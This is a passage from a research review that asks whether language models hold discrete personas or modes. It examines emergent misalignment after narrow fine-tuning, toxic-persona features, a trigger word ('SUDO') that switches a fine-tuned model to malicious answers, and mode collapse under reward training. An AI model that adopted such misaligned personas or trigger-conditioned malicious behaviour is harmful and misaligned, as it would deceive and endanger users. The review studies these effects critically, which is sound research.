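The drift curves are averages over many conversations. If the model switched modes suddenly in every conversation, at a turn that varied evenly from 1 to 15, the average would still fall in a nearly straight line. Telling whether a model changes gradually or suddenly would require looking at individual conversations.

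### The case for separate regions

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, make the most explicit case for discrete personas. They ask which part of the system a mind would belong to, if a language model has anything like one. A persona could be an answer only if it has boundaries, so they propose that the space of characters contains separate regions, or basins of attraction. Such a region must be privileged (the model tends to end up there) and sticky (it tends to stay). It must also govern behavior across many unrelated subjects.

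Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three regions. They are most confident about the Assistant, because post-training targets it directly and the model leaves it only under pressure from the conversation. The second is an "evil" persona. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on advice about extreme sports push models in very similar directions, although the training data have little in common. They cite a 2026 study by Ududec and colleagues, which found that a model was hard to steer back once a conversation had brought it into this persona. The third is a character that claims to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this character Aura, and users have written to him about meeting such a character after long conversations. One of Lu and colleagues' test conversations produced something similar.

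This evidence is suggestive, but most of it also fits a continuum. A model whose trait varies smoothly would also stay near its default until something pushed it away. Two kinds of fine-tuning can move a model in the same direction without moving it into the same bounded region. The fine-tuning results, like the training runs in the previous section, also compare different models rather than different behaviors within one model.

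Stickiness would be the most informative property, because in a basin the effect of a small push fades while that of a larger push lasts. Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position on the Assistant Axis from the user's latest message. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, which counts against strong stickiness. But messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other, so a model that stayed where it was could produce a similar result. A more informative test would let a conversation drift and then switch to an ordinary task, such as help with a spreadsheet, to see whether the position stays shifted.

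Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are shallower. A model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. A helpful assistant that plays Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona does not. On this view, hundreds of roles could blend into one another while only a few personas underlie them. The distinction is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If researchers find a stable character between two regions, a defender can call it a role unless the criteria for a persona were fixed beforehand.

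### Editing a conversation's stored activations

Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using the conversation that leads to Aura. When a model processes a token, each layer stores some of the results. The model uses this record of its earlier processing when it processes later tokens.

In the first experiment, they capped the activations only while the model was writing its replies. This kept the replies near the Assistant end of the axis. But while the model was reading the user's messages, its position on the axis was almost the same with and without the cap. So the persona doesn't seem to stay active during the user's turns. During those turns, the axis may instead track what the user is like.

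If so, something must carry the persona across the gap. In the second experiment, they kept the text of the conversation unchanged and shifted the stored activations toward the Assistant by about 15%, at 16 of the 64 layers and only for words the model had written. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It answered "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and "language model" every time with it. A judge model also scored answers to twelve further questions, with ten samples each, from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

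If the edit had no effect, a split as clean as ten against ten would arise by chance about once in 92,000 experiments, so the edit clearly changed the answers in this conversation. But this was one conversation with one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary.

The experiment is good evidence that a model picks up its current persona partly from its own earlier states, but weak evidence for separate regions. A shift along a continuous trait could also change every answer to a single question, if the trait crossed the point where one answer becomes more likely than the other. The average score of 2.1 could mean that all the answers moved partway, or that most moved fully and some did not move. Testing edits of several sizes would help distinguish a continuous trait from separate regions. If the trait is continuous, the scores should change gradually as the edit grows. If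 the regions are separate, the scores should stay nearly constant and then jump.

The stored activations follow from the network and the text so far, so they don't contain a secret choice of persona. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a server that rebuilds them from the transcript gets practically the same values.

### The case for a continuum

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested about 1,500 synthetic personas and 500 literary characters, many more than Lu and colleagues. They asked each persona 40 questions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and represented the persona by its average activation minus the average for a neutral prompt. They concluded that the points lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. This is compatible with the 4 to 19 components above, because the two studies used different models and measured different things. A curved surface can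 have fewer dimensions than the flat space needed to contain it, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that needs two dimensions.

The shortest route along a curved surface may not be a straight line through the surrounding space. Xu and colleagues approximated routes along the surface by moving between neighboring personas. They then took sets of three personas and tested whether the distances showed which of two behaved more like the third. Distances along the surface were right in 66% to 68% of cases, compared with 61% to 62% for straight-line distances and an expected 50% for guessing.

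They then steered the models to ten points along the route between two personas and had them talk for at least 20 turns at each point. For pairs where the route bends most, Llama's replies at a given point were more similar to each other on the curved route (0.72 on average) than on the straight one (0.58). Human raters scored the curved-route conversations 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness and the straight-route ones 3.41. A model that flipped between the two original personas would probably have given less consistent replies, so these intermediate characters seem to be usable personas in their own right. This is evidence against any version of the region hypothesis in which the space between personas is empty or unstable.

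But the curved route is designed to pass close to other personas on the list. Its success shows that the list contains many characters a model can play, with small steps between them. The straight route did worse because its midpoints can fall in sparsely populated space, which would also be expected if there were gaps between personas. Xu and colleagues also found that professional roles form dense clusters and that fictional characters are more isolated. They acknowledge that using one average per persona hides how much the persona varies between contexts. Steering can also force a network into states it would never reach through ordinary sampling.

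Other work shows that researchers can turn a trait up or down by degrees. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, trained a simple classifier to tell activations with a persona instruction from those without one, removed the direction that it used, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. The removed directions together form the persona's subspace. They then multiplied the part of the activation in that subspace by a number β:

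new activation = content part + β × persona part

Setting β to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the persona part. As β rose from −2 to 2, the trait generally became stronger, in two models and for six "personas", though some of these, such as using emojis and replying in Chinese, are habits of style more than characters. Trait strength was also averaged over many answers, and as with the training runs in the previous section, an average can rise smoothly because a growing share of answers has the trait in full.

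### Subnetworks for different personalities

The title *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stronger form of discreteness, in which each persona has its own part of the network. Ye, Wang and colleagues started with a small set of example answers for each persona. They scored each connection by multiplying the size of its weight by the average activity of its input on those examples. They kept the highest-scoring connections and set the others to zero. The pattern of kept and removed connections, called a mask, makes the model behave more like the persona.

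On questions about seeking power, the best masks for Llama 2 13B matched the target persona in 56.5% of cases, compared with 41% for a written instruction and 64% for fine-tuning. Myers-Briggs, a popular scheme, sorts people into 16 personality types along four dimensions, and the masks for opposite poles of these dimensions differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. Some masks didn't produce the intended type, and one produced a neighboring type instead.

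Some difference between masks is inevitable, because even two random halves of one persona's examples would give slightly different scores and so slightly different masks. The difference between those two masks is the baseline for judging the 1% figure. For opposing personas, Ye and colleagues also have a second method, which assigns each important connection to whichever persona it serves better. This improves control, but it also makes the separation partly a product of the method. In both methods, the researchers impose the mask from outside. An unmodified model uses all its connections in every conversation, so the masks don't show that it ever switches from one subnetwork to another.

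### A switch and what sets it

The best candidate for a discrete internal state comes from *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which used sparse autoencoders to compare three situations in Gemma 3 4B. The model answered 7,500 prompts as the default Assistant, answered 30,000 as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and wrote a story for each of another 5,000. Most prompts expressed strong emotions, to bring out differences between the speakers.

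The role-played characters were closely related to the Assistant. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five speakers, including the dog. Features for the Assistant's traits and identity were mostly absent when the model wrote a story. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and content. This supports Beckmann and Butlin's view that many roles are shallow, and is a reason not to count each role as a separate persona.

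Danilov and colleagues also found two features that distinguish speaking as a character from speaking as an assistant who describes one. They call the underlying state Immersive Simulation Mode. Suppressing both features brought back the Assistant's usual manner, often with a preamble before the story or role. One feature behaves much like a switch. It was active in 7.7% of Assistant samples, in at least 90% of each role's samples and in every story a user had requested. When active, it was nearly as strong for the Assistant as for the roles. The second feature separates the two ways of speaking less clearly. It was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, where it was at most about a third as strong as in the roles. It was also active in just 45% of samples for the English teacher, whose style was closest to the Assistant's.

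Part of this on-off pattern comes from the study's autoencoder, which sets any value below a feature's threshold to zero. A quantity that varies smoothly will therefore appear to jump when it crosses the threshold. Danilov and colleagues use "mode" for a state that may be graded and that involves more than these two features.

Even if the switch is real, it doesn't follow that the same prompt sometimes leads to the immersive state and sometimes doesn't under ordinary sampling. The 7.7% figure can't establish this, because each Assistant prompt was sampled only once. The feature might always turn on for 7.7% of the prompts and never for the others, or it might turn on with a probability of 7.7% for every prompt. Sampling each prompt twice would distinguish these extremes. The feature's state would never differ between the two samples in the first case, but would differ for about 14% of prompts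 in the second.

The evidence suggests that the prompt is the main influence. The second feature was active in up to 23% of samples when the user expressed stress and 16% for anger, but very rarely for most other emotions. The first feature usually becomes active at the line break just before the model's answer. The model hasn't sampled any words by then, so the feature's value there is the same every time for a fixed prompt, apart from rounding. That value can explain why the model treats two prompts differently, but not why its answers to the same prompt vary.

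The second feature stays active over long stretches of a character's speech, so sampled words could affect it. Danilov and colleagues also followed conversations over ten turns, with another model playing the user. Given twelve emotional openings, Gemma entered the immersive state immediately. A similar feature they found in Llama 3.1 8B started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. With neutral openings, neither model entered that state. The simulated users had instructions to keep up the emotional tone, so the gradual rise in Llama may reflect continued pressure from the user, the model's own earlier replies, or both. In three of Llama's emotional conversations, the model repeated safety refusals instead of speaking theatrically, so an active feature doesn't fully determine what the model writes.

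## Models that give harmful answers only some of the time

Emergent misalignment is a good test case for hidden modes because researchers usually sample each question many times, and the same fine-tuned model gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same question.

### The original finding and its rates

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It did so in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites this gap as a reason to report every rate with the questions used to measure it.

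Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced cleaner examples by fine-tuning open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. In the original study, the most misaligned open-weight model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent answers 33% of the time.

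A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues doubted that the original effect was real. The commenter noted that on the registered questions, the insecure-code model's rate of 5.7% was hardly different from the 5.2% of a jailbroken GPT-4o (one that accepts harmful requests). The commenter also argued that bad medical advice is much closer to the test questions than code is, since most of those questions also ask for advice. An author replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting pyramid schemes and murder is still a large jump. They disagree about how far the harm spreads, but neither disputes that answers to the same question vary.

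### How a cut-off makes two kinds of answer

A judge model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence, and the answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence condition keeps gibberish out of the count. The coherence threshold varies, and Haseeb and Tahir (2026) set it at 70 in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*.

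This rule can split a smooth spread of scores into two groups. Suppose a model's alignment scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and fine-tuning moves the center from 75 to 43. The share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1% to 19%. The whole curve has moved down by 32 points, yet the rule classifies about a fifth of the answers as misaligned and the rest as fine.

Real scores seem to be more divided than that. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on insecure code, then had GPT-4o score 30 answers to each of the eight selected questions. GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93.3 to 41.9, with a standard error of 2.6. If nearly all 240 answers received a valid score, and the standard error treats them as independent, the scores have a standard deviation of about 40. On a scale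 from 0 to 100, a distribution with a single peak can't have a standard deviation above 33.3, or 35 if scores are rounded to multiples of ten. The scores therefore have at least two peaks, which a single peak moving downward would not produce.

Two peaks in the scores do not establish that the model has two modes. The scores pool answers to eight questions, so some of the split may come from differences between questions, and they include incoherent answers. The rate is also less reliable than it looks. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score. The same 700 answers gave a rate of 45%, 50% or 58%, depending on how Nadaf averaged over questions and whether answers close to the training topic counted.

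### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset made it broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activation increased most, they kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when added to or subtracted from the model's activations.

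The strongest of the ten features activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so they called it the toxic persona feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its average activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

These results suggest that if harmful modes exist, there is more than one. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models, which had misalignment rates of 17% to 35% after fine-tuning.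 A single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62% without harmful fine-tuning. In Gemma 2, three features produced different kinds of harm on the same prompt: a demand for worship, a set of rules for men and women, and an attempt to rally a mass movement.

Evidence that a feature controls the rate of harmful answers doesn't show how the feature varies between samples. If the model has separate modes, the feature should have two distinct levels across repeated answers to one prompt, with the harmful answers at the higher level. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over 44 prompts, which can't show whether it does. They also found that the feature rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. This could happen if the feature grew smoothly and answers turned harmful only past some threshold, or if there was a harmful mode that was still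 too rare to appear in the samples.

Their most suggestive evidence of a mode comes from reasoning models. After training that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona. The model generates this text before its answer, so it could be the early step that commits a conversation to a mode. We would want to know whether harmful answers come mainly after such a phrase, and whether the phrase also predicts the answers to unrelated questions.

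### One subspace behind several fine-tunes

Nadaf asked whether the persona exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B read the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the text was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the speaker was described. In each of four domains, Nadaf summarized these differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces for the four domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

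When Nadaf removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the removal may have eliminated more than a misaligned persona. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning cut the rate by about a third.

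Nadaf then added the persona direction to the original model in increasing doses, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. As with the training runs described earlier, a smooth rise in an average doesn't show whether there are modes. But every answer at a given dose received the same push, and only a minority were misaligned. Harmful answers can therefore appear only some of the time even when the added persona signal is constant, because the question and the sampled words vary.

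Haseeb and Tahir found shared parts at a finer scale, in the attention heads of a 3-billion-parameter model. They ranked the heads, which move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed the activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Replacing the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the original model's lowered the rates from 39%, 51% and 42% to 23%, 13% and 11%. This helps explain why different datasets have similar effects, but not why answers vary between samples.

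### Sensitivity to the training data

Some researchers take quick recovery as a sign that the ordinary persona remains intact and only needs to be reactivated. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o after it had been trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

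But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Their experiments show that a surface feature of the data, such as length, can produce what looks like a switch. They covered only one model and mainly one dataset, so they don't refute the result for GPT-4o.

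Other results also suggest that harmful answers at rates of a few percent are weak evidence of a malicious persona. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned models on harmless data. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, and after training on toilet humor, 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were. Those rates are close to the 6% that Betley and colleagues found on their registered questions. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of samples. The same code presented as teaching material led to 4.5% to 8.0%, although the teaching version had largely removed the effect in the original study.

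### Coherent and inverted personas

A persona should show in a model's descriptions of itself as well as in its advice. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on six fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 32B. They showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more. They also collected answers to 350 questions, and a judge scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. In the table, a question counts as harmful if at least one of ten answers scored above 3.

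| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models coherent, because their self-descriptions match their behavior, and call the other three inverted. When shown one of their own answers beside an invented alternative, the coherent models claimed 88% to 99% of their most harmful answers as their own. The insecure-code model claimed only 14% of its most harmful answers but 97% of its harmless ones.

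The comparison is between six models, each trained on different data, so it doesn't show whether a single model switches between modes. Six models are also too few to establish that there are two types, especially since the researchers trained each one only once. The split also matches who made the data, since Turner and colleagues made the three datasets used to train the coherent models and other teams made the rest. According to Vetter and colleagues, the makers of the legal and security data had filtered out overtly harmful answers. There may be no second type of persona, only differences of degree in how blatantly harmful the models' training data were.

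The method also pushes the identification rates toward 0% and 100%. The researchers asked about each pair ten times and recorded the majority choice. If a model chose the misaligned description 80% of the time, that description would be the majority choice on about 97% of pairs. A replication on Llama 3.1 70B gave less extreme results. The three coherent models claimed 90%, 81% and 67% of their most harmful answers, and the three inverted models claimed 41%, 30% and 25%. These rates could just as well be points on one scale as two separate groups.

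### One answer or ten

For every model, the share of questions with a harmful answer was higher in ten runs than in one. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the models give harmful answers inconsistently and that a test with few samples may underestimate the danger. The size of this gap depends on how the rate of harm varies between questions. If a question has a harm rate of p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

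1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Averaging this over questions gives very different results for models with the same single-run rate of 20%:

| Rates on individual questions | Harmful in one run | Harmful at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 20% | 89% |
| Beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 2.4 | 20% | 64% |
| 2% on half the questions, 38% on the other half | 20% | 59% |
| 100% on a fifth of questions, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% |

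The insecure-code model's 65% is therefore compatible with any average rate from 10% to 65%. For example, the rate could be 10% on every question, or it could average 20% and vary widely between questions. Each question starts a new conversation, so the runs are independent whether or not the model has modes, and a gap of any size could occur in either case. A gap does rule out the last row, where the answer depends only on the question.

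The security model's ten-run figure of 97% requires an average single-run rate of at least 30%. Suppose its harmful answers came from a mode that also governs how the model describes itself, and that the model enters this mode equally often whatever the question. It would then choose the misaligned description at least 30% of the time, and majority voting would still give that description for about seven of the 150 pairs, but it did so for none. Whatever makes the security model harmful apparently doesn't extend to its description of itself. The same argument fails for the insecure-code model, because its rate may be as low as 10% and majority voting would almost completely hide a mode that rare.

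### Extreme ratings in role-play

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to represent characters. They call this damage persona-model collapse. They gave each model 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and had it rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5 as each persona. They repeated each pairing of persona and statement ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

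Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Repeatability, measured as the inverse of the average standard deviation across repeated answers, fell by an average of 75% across four models with insecure code, and by 60% with secure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o's ten ratings spanned four or more points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and statement, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

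The model may jump between 0 and 5 because it has acquired an extreme response style, the survey researchers' term for a habit of choosing the ends of a scale whatever the question. This is a simpler explanation than a switch between personas. The low temperature exaggerates any such habit. A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power, so a model that gives 40% to a rating of 5 and 30% to a rating of 4 at a temperature of 1 will choose the 5 about 95% of the time. Modest changes in the underlying probabilities could therefore account for much of the rise to 73%.

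Low temperature has the opposite effect on the number of unstable combinations, 109, because it suppresses disagreement between repeats. For the less likely of two ratings to have even a 5% chance at a temperature of 0.1, the split between them at a temperature of 1 must be no wider than about 57% to 43%. More combinations would probably be unstable at ordinary temperatures.

Even so, the ratings can't reveal a mode. The researchers accepted the first token of each reply if it was a valid rating, so in nearly every case the model had sampled nothing beforehand. All ten repeats started from the same state and drew one digit from the same probabilities. If those probabilities favor both 0 and 5, the distribution has two peaks even though the model didn't enter a mode before answering. The researchers also sent each statement in a separate request, so the data can't show whether a jump in the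 rating of one statement goes with a jump in the rating of another.

Costa and Vicente offer two further observations in support of collapse. GPT-4o's instability isn't a general failure to follow instructions, because it answered all 300 repeats of a simple lookup task correctly. And in Qwen3-235B they measured how many directions carry the differences between 1,000 personas, using the participation ratio

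(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. It equals the number of directions when all have the same variance, and 1 when a single direction has all of it. At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model. Across all 94 layers, though, the average difference from the secure-code model was only half a percentage point, and they trained each version once. If collapse is the right explanation, an occasional harmful answer may come from a model that fails to keep to any character, with no second character behind it.

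### Switching on a trigger

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained single models to behave in two quite different ways. They paired each of 500 requests with a harmless answer, then paired the same requests with malicious answers and added a trigger such as "SUDO" to the start of those prompts. After fine-tuning on all 1,000 examples, the models expressed the malicious character strongly when the prompt contained the trigger and stayed close to normal when it didn't.

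Su and colleagues call this persona switching. Here it counts as dependence on the prompt, because a visible word determines which pattern appears. They score how strongly a trait appears by averaging over many answers, so the score doesn't show whether answers still vary when the trigger is present. To find hidden modes, an analyst would have to keep the trigger fixed and look for groups among the resulting answers.

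### Competing modes or a single shift

Writers on AI safety forums have proposed two opposing explanations for emergent misalignment. In one, fine-tuning leads the model to infer a misaligned role, which then competes with the usual assistant role every time the model answers. Supporters point out that harmful answers are coherent across subjects but appear in only some samples, that a little good data reverses the effect, and that the role's name sometimes appears in the output of reasoning models. If fine-tuning had damaged the model's knowledge instead, they would expect random errors.

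The 20% rate is not evidence for this view, because all five accounts of it would produce such a rate. The individual harmful answers are coherent partly because the scoring rule discards incoherent ones. The length effect found by Rao and colleagues weakens the argument from quick recovery. The remaining evidence, that the reasoning models mention a role, is the part of the argument most worth testing.

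The opposing view is that fine-tuning moves the whole model in one direction. Its supporters compare a model's average activations in many roles before and after fine-tuning, and find that nearly all the roles shift in the same direction. Shifting the activations back reduces misalignment in some models. But a similar shift appears in fine-tuned models that stay aligned, so it may be a general effect of narrow training. A model could also shift as a whole and still have two modes, both shifted by the same amount.

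### Which accounts the results exclude

The table compares the results with the five accounts of a 20% rate from the start of the report.

| Result | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The same question gets both harmful and harmless answers | The question alone as the cause |
| Many first answers in new conversations are harmful | Drift over successive answers as the main cause |
| GPT-4.1's alignment scores have a standard deviation of about 40 | One distribution with a single peak for all answers |
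| Rates in Nadaf's model run from zero on some questions to nearly half on others | One distribution shared by all questions |
| Features, subspaces and attention heads control the rate | None of the five |
| Six fine-tunes divide into coherent and inverted | None of the five |
| Ratings in role-play become extreme and less repeatable | None of the five |
| A trigger turns a malicious character on | Hidden sampling as the cause of the difference between prompts with and without it |

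The remaining explanations are separate modes, a continuous trait, and a combination of two other accounts, in which each question has its own rate of harmful answers and chance alone decides each answer. With one answer per conversation, all three can produce exactly the same data, so telling them apart requires asking several questions from the same opening.

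## Loss of variety in model output

Answers can form groups simply because a model gives very few different ones. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". A plot of such answers would show one tight cluster and perhaps a few small ones, all of which could form without a persona.

This is an example of mode collapse, a loss of variety in which samples concentrate on a few typical answers although many others would be acceptable. The "mode" in the name is a peak of a distribution, so a collapsed model has too few peaks or peaks that are too narrow. A model could have two behavioral modes and still suffer mode collapse within each. Persona collapse involves many prompts instead of one: users assign a model hundreds of different characters, and the characters' answers come out too alike or fall into a few types. (The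 persona-model collapse that Costa and Vicente propose is supposed damage from harmful fine-tuning.)

Parikh and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) both trace the idea, as applied to language models, to "Mysteries of mode collapse", a 2022 post by Janus on the forum LessWrong. Since then, researchers have derived formulas for how training can narrow a model's answers, measured the narrowing in many models, and found signs that much of it begins before any training on human ratings.

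### How reward training concentrates answers

Late in post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning: the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to the version they started from, called the reference model. If p(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y, q(y) is the reference model's, and R(y) is the reward, training maximizes

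Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

p*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it into β ln Z minus β times the divergence between p and p*. Since a divergence can't be negative, the maximum is at p = p*.

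GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that low variety is often what this objective asks for, and no fault of the training algorithm. Z cancels when we compare two answers:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

A small difference in reward therefore becomes a large ratio of probabilities. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.05 makes the higher-reward answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, a split of 88% to 12%. With a β of 0.01, the higher-reward answer has a probability of more than 99.99%.

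When the rewards are equal, as often happens if a program marks answers right or wrong, the exponential equals 1 and the reference model's preferences remain unchanged. A correct answer that was 50 times rarer than another stays 50 times rarer, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. By the formula above, two equally good answers become equally likely if the rarer one receives a bonus of β ln(q(common)/q(rare)). For the 50-fold gap, this bonus is about 0.2 when β is 0.05. In their experiments, changing the rewards this way increased variety without lowering quality.

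Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes collapse or protects against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But with a β of 0.001, the worse answer in the example would have a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, so it would never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward and holds that the penalty only counteracts it. These positions are compatible, because the penalty opposes collapse but is too weak at common settings to stop it.

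*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reason why variety can disappear even when all correct answers earn the same reward. Ideally, training would filter out the reference model's wrong answers and keep all the variety among the right ones. But a real network may be unable to represent the resulting distribution. If the penalty is weak, training may then push the network toward a distribution it can represent, such as one that repeats a few reliably correct answers.

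The same formula shows what reward training can do to a finite mixture. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) considers a reference distribution made of normal components with the same standard deviation σ, and a reward of −λ(x − t)², which falls with the squared distance from a target t. Writing τ² for β/(2λ), a component with center μ ends up with

new center = (μτ² + tσ²) / (σ² + τ²)

new variance = σ²τ² / (σ² + τ²)

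The number of components doesn't change, but they become narrower and move toward the target. Suppose two equally common components have centers 3σ apart, the target is the center of one of them, and τ equals σ. The other center moves halfway to the target, and both standard deviations shrink by a factor of 1.4. The centers are now 2.1 new standard deviations apart, and the formula for p* gives weights of about 90% and 10%. The histogram has two peaks before training and one afterward, although both components still exist.

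### A preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, identify a cause of lost variety in the preference data rather than the algorithm. When people compare answers, they systematically favor familiar text, which the paper calls typicality bias. A reward function learned from those comparisons then favors familiar text too.

We can see the effect by assuming that the reward is an answer's true quality plus α ln q(y), so that answers the reference model finds likely score higher. Putting this into the formula for p* gives

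p*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β)

Among equally good answers, training raises the reference probabilities to a power above one. If α is twice β, the power is three, and a 60/40 split becomes 77/23, because 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064. The most likely answer gains even more when the remaining probability is spread over many answers. If one answer starts at 19% and nine others at 9% each, the first rises to 51%.

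Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, and a power of three corresponds to a temperature of one-third. Sampling at a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the bias for single-token answers, but not for longer ones, because temperature acts on each token separately while the bias in this formula acts on the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues address the loss of variety by asking the model for several answers along with a probability for each. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model may describe a varied distribution correctly but fail to reproduce it when asked for one answer at a time, and the remedy exploits this gap. Repetitive samples are therefore poor evidence that a model has lost its other answers.

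### Measurements in words, poems and stories

Parikh's census used 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received every prompt eight times in separate conversations, with a requested temperature of 1. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers from all models combined. When the prompt was to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer tended to give the same alternative. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

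Some models repeat themselves much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were the most typical of the group, gave about 1.2 different answers per category in eight tries. Phi-4, at the other extreme, gave about five.

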